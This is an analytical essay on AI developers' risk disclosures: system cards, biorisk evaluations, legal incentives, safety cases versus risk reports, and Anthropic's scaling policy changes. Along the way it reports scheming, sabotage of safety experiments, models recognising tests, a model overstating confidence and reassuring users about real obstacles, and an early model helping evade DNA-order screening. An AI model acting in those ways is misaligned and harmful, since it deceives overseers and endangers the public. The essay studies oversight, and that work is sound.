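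California's inspectors examined workplaces directly, as did the engineering colleges that rechecked Gujarat's factories. An inspector who finds a saw without a guard has found the hazard itself, whatever is written in the company's safety manual. The company can satisfy the inspector by fitting a guard, which also protects the worker's hand. Under Local Law 144, however, an employer can satisfy the city by publishing a number, without changing the tool.

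The California study can't prove that this is why the inspections worked, because it compared inspections with no inspections and had no group that received only a document audit. The chance of a fine, or just the attention, may explain part of the effect. Injuries are also common enough to count, so the agency can check whether its inspections work and change them if they don't.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to walking through the workplace is having outsiders test the model. But safety inspectors know what an unguarded saw looks like, while nobody has a full list of the ways a new model could be dangerous. If a regulator required a fixed set of tests, developers would prepare for those, and some of the tests would become as outdated as the rule about passwords.

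## What do published model cards and system cards leave out, and why?

Published cards contain many test results, but they often leave out why those results support the developer's conclusion. Outsiders can't tell whether the company kept this reasoning private or never worked it out. If the reasoning exists, a regulator can demand the document, but otherwise someone has to do the analysis. Legal risk gives developers a reason both to withhold such reasoning and to avoid producing it.

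### From model cards to system cards

The model card began as a document for people who wanted to use someone else's model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed one or two pages describing what a model was for, how its developers had trained and tested it, and where it might fail. They cared most about how well a model worked for different groups of people. One of their sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. It gives separate error rates for men and women and for younger and older faces, so a company that wanted to use the program on photographs of pensioners could check how well it worked on older faces.

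*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers usually described how they had trained a model, but far fewer filled in the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. Most of these developers had little to fear from a lawsuit, so legal caution is unlikely to be the main reason. A likelier reason is that testing a model properly takes more work than describing how it was made.

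System cards came later. OpenAI published one with its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another with GPT-4 in 2023. By September 2026 they had become very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, with chapters on cyberattacks, the model's honesty and its welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, has a public change log showing that OpenAI corrected results from a misconfigured health test within three weeks.

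California accepts system cards as legally required transparency reports, so a prosecutor could now quote a document that began as advice to users.

### How two developers judged the same danger

These two cards make a good comparison because both companies had to decide whether their model could help experts create a new kind of biological weapon. A model meets Anthropic's threshold, CB-2, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would need. It meets OpenAI's threshold, Critical, if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Both companies concluded that their model fell short, but they already treat their models as meeting a lower threshold, being able to help less skilled people make known weapons.

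Each company used a test from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The test uses a harmless virus that doctors use to carry genes into cells. The AI model has to predict which altered versions of the virus's outer shell will still package the genes. Someone who could predict this reliably would need fewer laboratory experiments to design a medicine or a weapon.

| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
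|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge 1,000 altered shells without labelled examples | Score 1,100 altered shells after seeing 5,000 labelled examples |
| Human baseline | None | None reported |
| Notable or alarming result | Beating a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available protein model | A score of 0.600, where a simple use of ESM-2 gets 0.288 |
| Actual result | Above the line | 0.528, below the line |
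| Role in the conclusion | An early indicator, outweighed by expert judgement | One of four tests, all below their lines |

The scores aren't comparable because the companies set different tasks and measured success differently. Their cutoffs also mean very different things. Anthropic's model passed a fairly low cutoff, and Anthropic then explained why this wasn't enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI's model easily beat the simple method, but OpenAI had set its cutoff much higher.

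Anthropic did have a human baseline for another test. The model received RNA sequences with scores for an unknown property and had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given this task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for biologists who use machine learning. Anthropic considered the model's ability "notable" if its average beat 75% of them. The model met that threshold in both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in that job market.

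This comparison may understate the model's abilities. The *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources when their time is valued at typical salaries and the model's work at its price. The review still agrees that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2.

Anthropic's conclusion depended mainly on assessments by people who had worked with the model. Biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts thought it was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Reviewers found that it rarely had new ideas, presented guesses as figures and reassured users about real obstacles until someone challenged it.

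In another, less reassuring exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans apart. Anthropic accepts that generalists using the model largely overcame their lack of expertise. The result is still compatible with Anthropic's conclusion, because overcoming that gap is not the same as replacing a world-leading specialist. But the company doesn't explain what result in this exercise, or what expert rating, would have changed its conclusion.

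Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews system cards in detail, had the same complaint about Anthropic's next model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz agreed that the model didn't cross CB-2 but asked how much higher the number would have to be for it to cross. Without an answer, a reader can't tell whether worse results would have changed the conclusion.

OpenAI's card is stronger on this point because it gives a threshold for alarm on every test, but it is weaker at explaining where the thresholds come from. For the three newest tests, OpenAI based the thresholds, which it calls preliminary, on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It doesn't report how well human biologists would do. On a test of how mutations affect a protein, for example, the model scored 0.40 and the threshold was 0.60, but the card doesn't explain why 0.50 would have been acceptable.

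OpenAI's tests also don't fully cover its threat model. OpenAI names creative ideas and the design of new pathogens as separate obstacles to making a new weapon, but in all four tests, the model makes predictions relevant to design. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes exploratory tests that OpenAI added in November, including one that grades how original a model's methods are. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests that informed its assessments separately from "informational" ones, which helps readers see which results could have changed the conclusion.

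OpenAI's argument is clearer for its lower threshold. One of the tests has 322 questions about laboratory problems with viruses. In earlier research, 36 virologists answered an average of 22% correctly, and OpenAI set its line at 31%, roughly the score that a fifth of them would beat. Astra scored 56%, or 63% if its refusals count as correct answers. It passed three of the four tests at this level, so OpenAI applied the matching safeguards. A reader could reasonably dispute whether exam questions predict success in a laboratory, but can see that OpenAI's conclusion depends on that assumption.

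The headline finding can also leave out how worried a company was. When it released the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic called its CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It added restrictions to that model and to Mythos 5.1 without declaring that either had crossed the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that many real decisions involve this kind of uncertainty, and proposes warning levels between the thresholds so that a company could report growing concern without having to choose between "crossed" and "not crossed".

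### How large are the gaps across the industry?

Two cards are too few to show what is normal, and the broader measurements cover different things. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from the training data to how people use the finished product. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of this fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and included companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The lower average therefore doesn't show that the typical company now discloses a third less than it used to.

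Companies tend to publish the results of capability and risk tests, but they disclose less about how they ran the tests, whether anyone could repeat them and whether outsiders were involved. They also say little about overlap between training data and test questions. Readers need this information to interpret a score, because a model trained on the answers can score highly without having the ability being tested.

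Companies' safety frameworks have gaps too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a supporting quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

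A standard from an old industry may be unfair to a new one, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion. The difference was largest in governance, with a median of 20% against a possible 75%. Governance includes matters such as who can stop a release, which a company can document without any scientific breakthrough.

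Most frameworks scored close to zero on finding previously unknown risks. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Developers used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, and said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Seven of the 12 got no points for involving internal auditors.

These scores measure what companies wrote down. A company might search hard for unknown risks without saying so in its framework, or promise a search and never carry it out. Stelling and colleagues also warn that they checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. The low scores are therefore strong evidence that companies have made few commitments outsiders can hold them to, but weaker evidence that they manage risk badly.

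The most direct criticism of the reasoning in cards is *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 essay by Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking AI companies' safety practices. It examined reports from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found that the companies often reported that their models did well on biology and hacking tests, then concluded that the models weren't too dangerous without explaining why. Stein-Perlman also thought the tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities, and that the companies published too little for outsiders to tell by how much. The essay is one critic's reading of a small number of reports, without a scoring system like the one for frameworks, and it predates the 2026 cards. In its list of weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tries to give the missing explanation, but it doesn't say how much a model would have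 to improve to become too dangerous.

### Telling a missing disclosure from a missing analysis

If a card gives a model's score on a hacking test but not how much computing power the testers let it use, the card leaves out a figure the testers must know. If the card instead says that the score indicates "low risk" without explaining why, the company might have a detailed argument on file, or it might have relied only on a few people's intuition.

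The outside critique of Anthropic's biology finding objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's biological risk. Anthropic writes that outside evaluators contribute to its decisions, and outsiders did rate the model and grade some tests, but neither fact shows whether anyone independent checked the final judgement. OpenAI, by contrast, reported results from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks.

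If companies do careful work and publish only part of it, writing with an auditor in mind may have sharpened their analysis without readers being able to see it. If the published text is all there is, polished wording may have replaced analysis. A longer card doesn't settle which is true, since a company can add 50 pages of results without connecting any of them to the conclusion.

### Why an honest sentence can be expensive

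Suppose a company's analysts think there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The company could publish that estimate or write only that the model "does not cross the threshold". If the model later contributes to a disaster, victims' lawyers could use the published estimate to show that the company knew about the danger and released the model anyway. But if the company had left the estimate out, a prosecutor might call the shorter statement misleading.

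California's SB 53 creates the second of these risks by forbidding misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect a developer that makes an honest mistake. The exemption could also encourage analysis, because a company with records of careful work could more easily show that its statement was reasonable.

A company's lawyers may consider it safest to say less. A vague sentence is harder to prove false than a precise one, so "we continue to assess the risk as low" is legally safer than a percentage. Lawyers might also discourage staff from writing down a worrying estimate at all. The company would then lack the analysis as well as the disclosure, since nobody can check or improve an argument that exists only in conversation. This is an inference from the incentives, and there is no good evidence of how often it happens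 at AI companies.

Federal regulators have made the risk more concrete. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. The FTC protects American consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices. On October 14, it sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

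Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) gives more detail from Curi's story, which relied on a person familiar with the investigation. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so the demands don't show that either company did anything wrong. Asking for marketing and incident records together would make sense if the agency wanted to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

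A company can't count on keeping its self-criticism out of such a case. Some American courts have considered a privilege for honest internal reviews, reasoning that companies will stop writing them if opponents can use them in court. But in *FTC v. TRW* (1980), a federal appeals court declined to apply that privilege against an FTC demand. Confidential legal advice has stronger protection, which gives companies a reason to have lawyers run sensitive reviews. But the lawyers may then withhold the results from some people, including the engineers who could fix the problem.

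The FTC also plans to send demands to other AI organisations, according to Curi's source. If those organisations include outside testers, the testers would have to consider how their notes might look in court. A tester who writes "this looks terrifying" and later finds an innocent explanation may keep that first thought private next time.

### What redaction hides

When developers redact text, readers can at least see that something is missing. Redaction is sometimes clearly right, as with details that would help someone build a weapon. California lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

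Redaction becomes a problem when a conclusion depends on the redacted material. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, partly because internal measures didn't show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Many of those measures are missing from the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic calls them sensitive, and competitors would like to know how fast its research is moving.

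The public therefore can't check whether the figures were well below the line or very close to it. In November, Mowshowitz reported that METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR may have defined the speed-up differently, and its estimate came two months after the card. But if the true figure is near 2, small choices about how to measure it could decide the result.

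Giving a regulator or outside reviewer an unredacted copy would solve part of this problem. The European AI Office already receives such copies. The public would still have to trust that the regulator or reviewer understood the figures and was free to object.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so it matters which promises the framework contains. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, while a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, describes how the company meets its legal duties, including those under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

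This separation could protect ambitious promises. Suppose Anthropic wants to try having outside experts review every risk report, but doesn't know whether it can find enough of them. In a legally binding document, its lawyers might insist on adding "where appropriate" or remove the promise. In a voluntary policy, the company can make a firm promise, learn from the attempt and revise it later. It can also change the policy as the science changes without arguing about whether it has broken the law.

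The same separation could make it hard to see how little is binding. A reader who sees a strong promise in the voluntary policy may assume that California can enforce it, when the compliance framework contains a weaker one. A company could also move its most demanding promises out of the enforceable document while still publicizing them. There is no evidence here that Anthropic has done so, and checking would require comparing both documents line by line over time. Stelling and colleagues also note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

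The protection is also incomplete. SB 53's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk is separate from its rule about following one's framework, so a developer can still be liable for such statements in a document it calls voluntary. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it could try the same argument with safety promises.

Anthropic's separation of its voluntary promises from its legal ones also does little for the analysts, whose scientific judgement still has legal consequences. Anthropic made a single finding that Mythos 5.1 had crossed neither the CB-2 threshold in its voluntary policy nor the matching tier in its compliance framework. If the biologists had concluded otherwise, that conclusion would have had consequences under both documents.

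### What companies reported about their own pollution

The best evidence on whether legal exposure makes companies less candid comes from environmental law. American companies often audit their own factories and may find that they have broken the law. Since the 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived punitive fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. The agency hoped that companies would look harder for violations if they had less to fear from finding them.

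*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies reported under this policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor. They were more likely than the ones the EPA found to involve missing paperwork, and less likely to involve pollution.

We would expect this pattern if companies hid serious problems, but it could have other explanations. Companies that audit themselves may be unusually careful and have few serious violations to report. Paperwork errors are also easier to find than emissions. The study therefore shows that a rise in self-reported violations is poor evidence that companies are revealing their worst problems, but it doesn't prove that they are hiding them.

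*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) came closer to measuring the effect of legal exposure. Factories were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The same was true if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. Immunity and enforcement both seem to have encouraged disclosure. Enforcement may have done so because a company that expects an inspector to find a problem gains little by staying silent.

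Disclosure is only useful if companies then improve. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel followed American factories covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones kept their commitments to police themselves. Factories were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through. The researchers didn't assign inspections or threats at random, so other differences between the factories may explain part of these results.

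These results suggest that AI companies would be more candid under regular inspections, with some protection for honest disclosures, than under occasional threatening demands for documents. This inference rests on an imperfect comparison. An inspector can check a factory's emissions against a legal limit, but no instrument can measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. An AI company that stays silent about a worrying judgement is therefore less likely to be caught than a factory that conceals a leak.

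### Are AI developers still candid?

Developers have published awkward findings in recent cards despite their legal exposure. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking, which required stricter safeguards even inside the company. It also disclosed that one of its older biology tests was flawed because some versions of the model had inferred part of the setup from a variable's name. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. California's rules had applied for eight months by then.

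A developer's admission that its model has crossed a risk threshold is better evidence of candour than criticism of the model's limitations, because the admission brings new duties and attracts regulators. When Anthropic writes that its model has poor scientific judgement, by contrast, the criticism also supports its finding that the model isn't dangerous enough to cross the CB-2 threshold.

Information kept flowing after the October demands, too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the early access its testers received to OpenAI's next model on October 26. With some outer safeguards switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. SecureBio published these results in December, although OpenAI might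 have preferred to keep them private while under investigation. But OpenAI had already fixed the problem, which made it much less damaging to reveal than an unsolved one.

Public documents can't show which findings developers decided to leave out. The FTC's investigation might reveal them if it leads to a court case and internal records become public. Researchers could then compare what a company's staff wrote about a model before release with what the company published in the card.

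## Should a developer argue that a model is safe or report how risky it is?

For now, a developer will probably learn more by reporting how risky a model is than by arguing that it is safe, because staff writing a risk report can describe a danger without having to explain it away. But a safety case constrains the release decision more. If the argument for safety fails, the developer should not release the model, whereas managers can still release a model even if staff conclude in a risk report that it is dangerous.

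### What developers gain from having to argue

Buhl and colleagues value safety cases partly because they let developers choose the tests and safeguards that suit each system. Wilkinson valued the same flexibility in the offshore industry's safety cases.

A safety case also has to connect the evidence to a decision. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes existing tests of safeguards as a patchwork that is hard to relate to real decisions. The paper's hypothetical developer has testers attack an AI assistant's safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to get past them, and uses that estimate to calculate how much the assistant would help people who want to cause harm. Without the calculation, managers might know that breaking the safeguards took 40 hours, but not whether that is enough to deter anyone.

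Joshua Clymer, who also worked on an early proposal for AI safety cases, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), expects most of their benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers. He says that if he hadn't thought about safety cases, he would have missed that a model could have a flaw too rare to appear in tests but common enough to matter in use. Suppose a model turns hostile in one conversation out of a million. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have only about a 1% chance of seeing this, but it will happen about 100 times in 100 million conversations with the public. Clymer worries that one hostile copy might then persuade the others to turn hostile too. He tentatively suggests using models with different flaws, so that they wouldn't all fail in the same way.

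This is only one researcher's recollection, but it clearly shows someone finding a hazard because he had to complete an argument. Clymer was thinking about future systems and had no release date to meet, and staff may not think as freely two weeks before a launch. He thinks that, for now, companies should report the risks they observe. He says safety cases take more work and would restrict AI development more tightly, which makes them harder to win political support for.

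### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* that writing a safety case damages the analysis because it puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". Leveson made much the same complaint about safety cases in other industries, but Greenblatt adds a reason specific to AI companies. He thinks a company that couldn't write a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway. Its staff would then be defending a decision that nobody intended to change, under pressure to make the company look good.

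Greenblatt would instead have companies collect evidence on both sides. His ideal risk report covers incidents, security mistakes and broken commitments, and includes interviews with employees about how dangerous they think the situation is. It also identifies risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. It wouldn't have to estimate the overall risk, as long as it contained all the significant information a reader would need to do so.

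He applies the same reasoning to individual tests. He worries that some researchers are building tests that could support a safety case if a model passes but wouldn't change anyone's actions if it fails. He thinks such a test is worth much less than one that could give outsiders clear evidence of danger or help a developer choose between safeguards.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that Greenblatt's approach drops the developer's burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, it can be true both that the company can't show the model is safe, which suggests stopping, and that nobody has shown it is dangerous, which suggests going ahead. Developers also control much of the evidence and can avoid looking for more. A report that only collects what they found could therefore make a model look safe just because little is known about it.

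Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, and that they should say so when they can no longer argue convincingly that a model is safe. A risk report could even include a safety case for others to criticise. But he expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults wouldn't be enough to provoke strong action. This political forecast is more convincing for voluntary safety cases than for those submitted to a regulator that can reject them.

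### A yes-or-no claim about an uncertain danger

Safety cases usually end in a claim that is either true or false, such as "this model is acceptably safe". Barrett and colleagues have proposed making the claims probabilistic, so that readers can see how confident the developer is. If a safety case depends on four independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the developer should be only about 81% sure that all four are true. Without these probabilities, a reader who sees four well-supported claims may assume that the conclusion is just as well supported.

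It would be much harder to be confident that more advanced systems are safe. Greenblatt has considered what it would take to show that a company's AI would pose less than a 0.25% risk of existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime. One danger is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate. Even if the evidence were unusually favourable, Greenblatt might still think there was a 3% chance that a model was scheming. The developer would then need further evidence or safeguards strong enough to cut the risk about twelvefold. He puts the chance that leading companies will manage this at under 20% if they build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years. These numbers are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, a company that had to claim such a high level of safety would be tempted to exaggerate.

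*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a different criticism, that what it calls "alignment safety cases" for the most capable AI systems depart from many foundational methods in safety-critical industries, which limits their effectiveness. If that is right, some of the weaknesses Greenblatt expects come from poor technique, and AI developers could correct them by learning from older industries. However, older industries often have long records of how their equipment fails, and the Nimrod safety case was poor even though established methods were available.

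### What Anthropic learned from its first attempt

Anthropic has tried writing such an argument about a model already in use. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, for example by tampering with safety experiments or stealing a copy of itself. The work took about six months and required information from hundreds of people.

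Bowman's team had planned to make three largely separate arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't want to, and that staff would catch it if it tried. None worked well enough on its own. Without monitoring, models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The evidence that the model had no hidden hostile intentions was fairly good, but couldn't rule out rare lapses. The company also lacked some of the infrastructure needed to show that it would catch sabotage in time.

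The team instead described nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, and used dozens of smaller claims to argue that each was unlikely. While doing so, they found that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered in two or three of the nine. They also learned which research would most strengthen the argument. Bowman says that the team had spent more than two years on misalignment safety cases, including exercises about hypothetical models, but that working with a real model changed the team's focus dramatically.

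This supports the sharpening hypothesis better than most of the evidence from other industries, because Bowman can name a weakness that the writing revealed. But Bowman's employer ran the project, and the report came out months after the model, too late to affect the original decision to release it, though it could still improve security.

It is also hard to say whether arguing for safety or reporting risk led the staff to find the file problem. Anthropic called the document a risk report because "safety case" often implies a rigour that AI safety hasn't reached. But the document argued at length that the risk was very low, and Bowman's title calls it a safety case. The staff found the problem by asking how a catastrophe could happen and who would notice, and they could have asked those questions under either name.

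### Karnofsky's account of working under the old policy

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, helped develop the idea behind such policies in 2023 and joined the company full-time in January 2025. In February 2026, he described two very different effects of having to justify the company's safety measures.

The good effect came from a report on ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of protections against theft of the model and against people using it to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated the protections in May 2025 and wrote the report to explain to its board and the public why they were good enough. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that collecting the information in one place showed the company its biggest weaknesses and which parts of its argument mattered most. The report also influenced later decisions, because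 when staff considered weakening a safeguard or exempting a customer from it, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update.

The burden of proof can affect how early safeguards are introduced. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger, customers might still have been using the model without those protections.

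The bad effect came from the next thresholds, for models that could help moderately well-resourced state programmes build weapons or dramatically speed up AI research. People at Anthropic generally understood that if a model crossed one, the company would need security strong enough to keep out state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in the time available without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or doing something almost as drastic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed the thresholds and that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wished it weren't in that position.

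This was when the evidence had become hardest to interpret. That month, Anthropic wrote on its policy page that ruling out an earlier threshold for AI research was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". This subjectivity gave staff more room to favour the evidence that let the company continue.

Karnofsky had spent a year pushing for the change he was defending, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. Still, people inside a company rarely admit that its risk assessments were under pressure, and he also credits the old policy with some successes. He says that strong protections against misuse were ambitious but achievable, so people worked towards them. The next goals were not achievable, in his account, which gave people a reason to deny that those goals applied to them.

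### How Anthropic changed its policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8 and keeps this structure.

| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
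|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or release dangerous models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To publish an assessment of the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
| If a model crosses the next threshold before stronger safeguards are ready | Pause | No automatic pause |
| Main exception | Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones | Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't |
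| Security against the theft of models by states | Generally understood as a requirement for Anthropic at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. The company must say whether it believes its models have crossed any thresholds, how much risk remains after its safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk. It also commits to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. The report does not have to conclude that the risk is low. If risk is high across the industry, Anthropic can argue that its own models add little to it, but must then describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

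The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve the report. In April, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

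Anthropic still supports something very close to a safety case. It recommends that all leading developers be required to make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause a catastrophe, and that third parties decide whether each argument is good enough. It objects to holding itself to that standard while its competitors do not.

The new policy hasn't removed the habit of arguing for safety either. Writers who are free to reach any conclusion may still start with the one their company prefers. The table of contents of Anthropic's August risk report shows a misalignment chapter organised around claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and "Threat modeling is sufficient". The chapter has a section on limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. But its main argument still goes from claims about safety to a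 conclusion about risk, the order that Greenblatt and Leveson distrust.

### Does a finding matter if nothing follows from it?

Karnofsky argues that the change will make it easier for people to be honest about risk, because honesty won't force the company to stop. The record of German banks supports this, because their estimates were much less biased when they didn't affect how much capital the banks needed. But the less biased estimates did nothing to make the banks safer. Similarly, an accurate finding that a model is dangerous is of limited use if the company then releases the model with the same safeguards.

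Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, were at first rather negative about the new policy but later saw it more positively. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and they doubt that a report justifying a risky release would attract as much attention. However, they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

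Williams and Freund compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the commitment and paused, but might have fallen behind less careful competitors. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why and published more information. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company won't follow.

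This argument is persuasive if those were the only choices. But Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have promised more without promising to pause, for example by requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. That requirement would be mild enough for staff to admit when it applied, and would still ensure that a worrying finding reached people who could act on it.

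Removing the automatic pause still leaves some reasons to understate risk. Staff asked to write a candid risk report know which conclusion the company needs under the European Code of Practice, and they know that customers and investors will read the report.

Anthropic hopes that public goals will motivate its staff instead. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety projects with nonbinding target dates, and the company reports on whether it has met them. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who runs faster when aiming for a personal record than for a world record. He expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to provide enough pressure, though he calls this an open question.

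A little evidence supports his view. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people to report such weaknesses. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on October 6. But the company chose the goal and judged the result itself. The project also didn't require it to delay a profitable model, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen if safety and sales conflicted.

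### Did Anthropic break its promises?

Critics of the new policy also object to replacing the old one. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic did call the old policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards would keep the risks acceptable.

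Anthropic can reply that the commitment was always conditional, because a footnote let it lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. It could also always revise the policy. Williams and Freund accept the exception but say that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment to pause was binding and didn't correct that impression. Karnofsky takes significant responsibility for the change and wishes the policy's first version hadn't given this impression. So the company may have followed the wording of its policy while disappointing people who had reasonably understood it to promise more.

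This matters for the quality of risk assessment because a threshold only constrains a company that expects to obey it. Anthropic dropped the automatic pause when its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Outsiders now have less reason to believe that any other voluntary commitment would last once it became burdensome. Mowshowitz concludes that trust is the policy's central principle, since Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

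Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by the time Anthropic rewrote its policy, and Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken their own commitments without also publishing risk reports. Karnofsky admits that the policy's text doesn't force a company to write a good report, but he hopes that outsiders will compare the reports and put pressure on companies with poor ones.

### The first threshold crossed under the new policy

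In an amended investor prospectus dated November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Karnofsky had thought the old policy discouraged this kind of finding.

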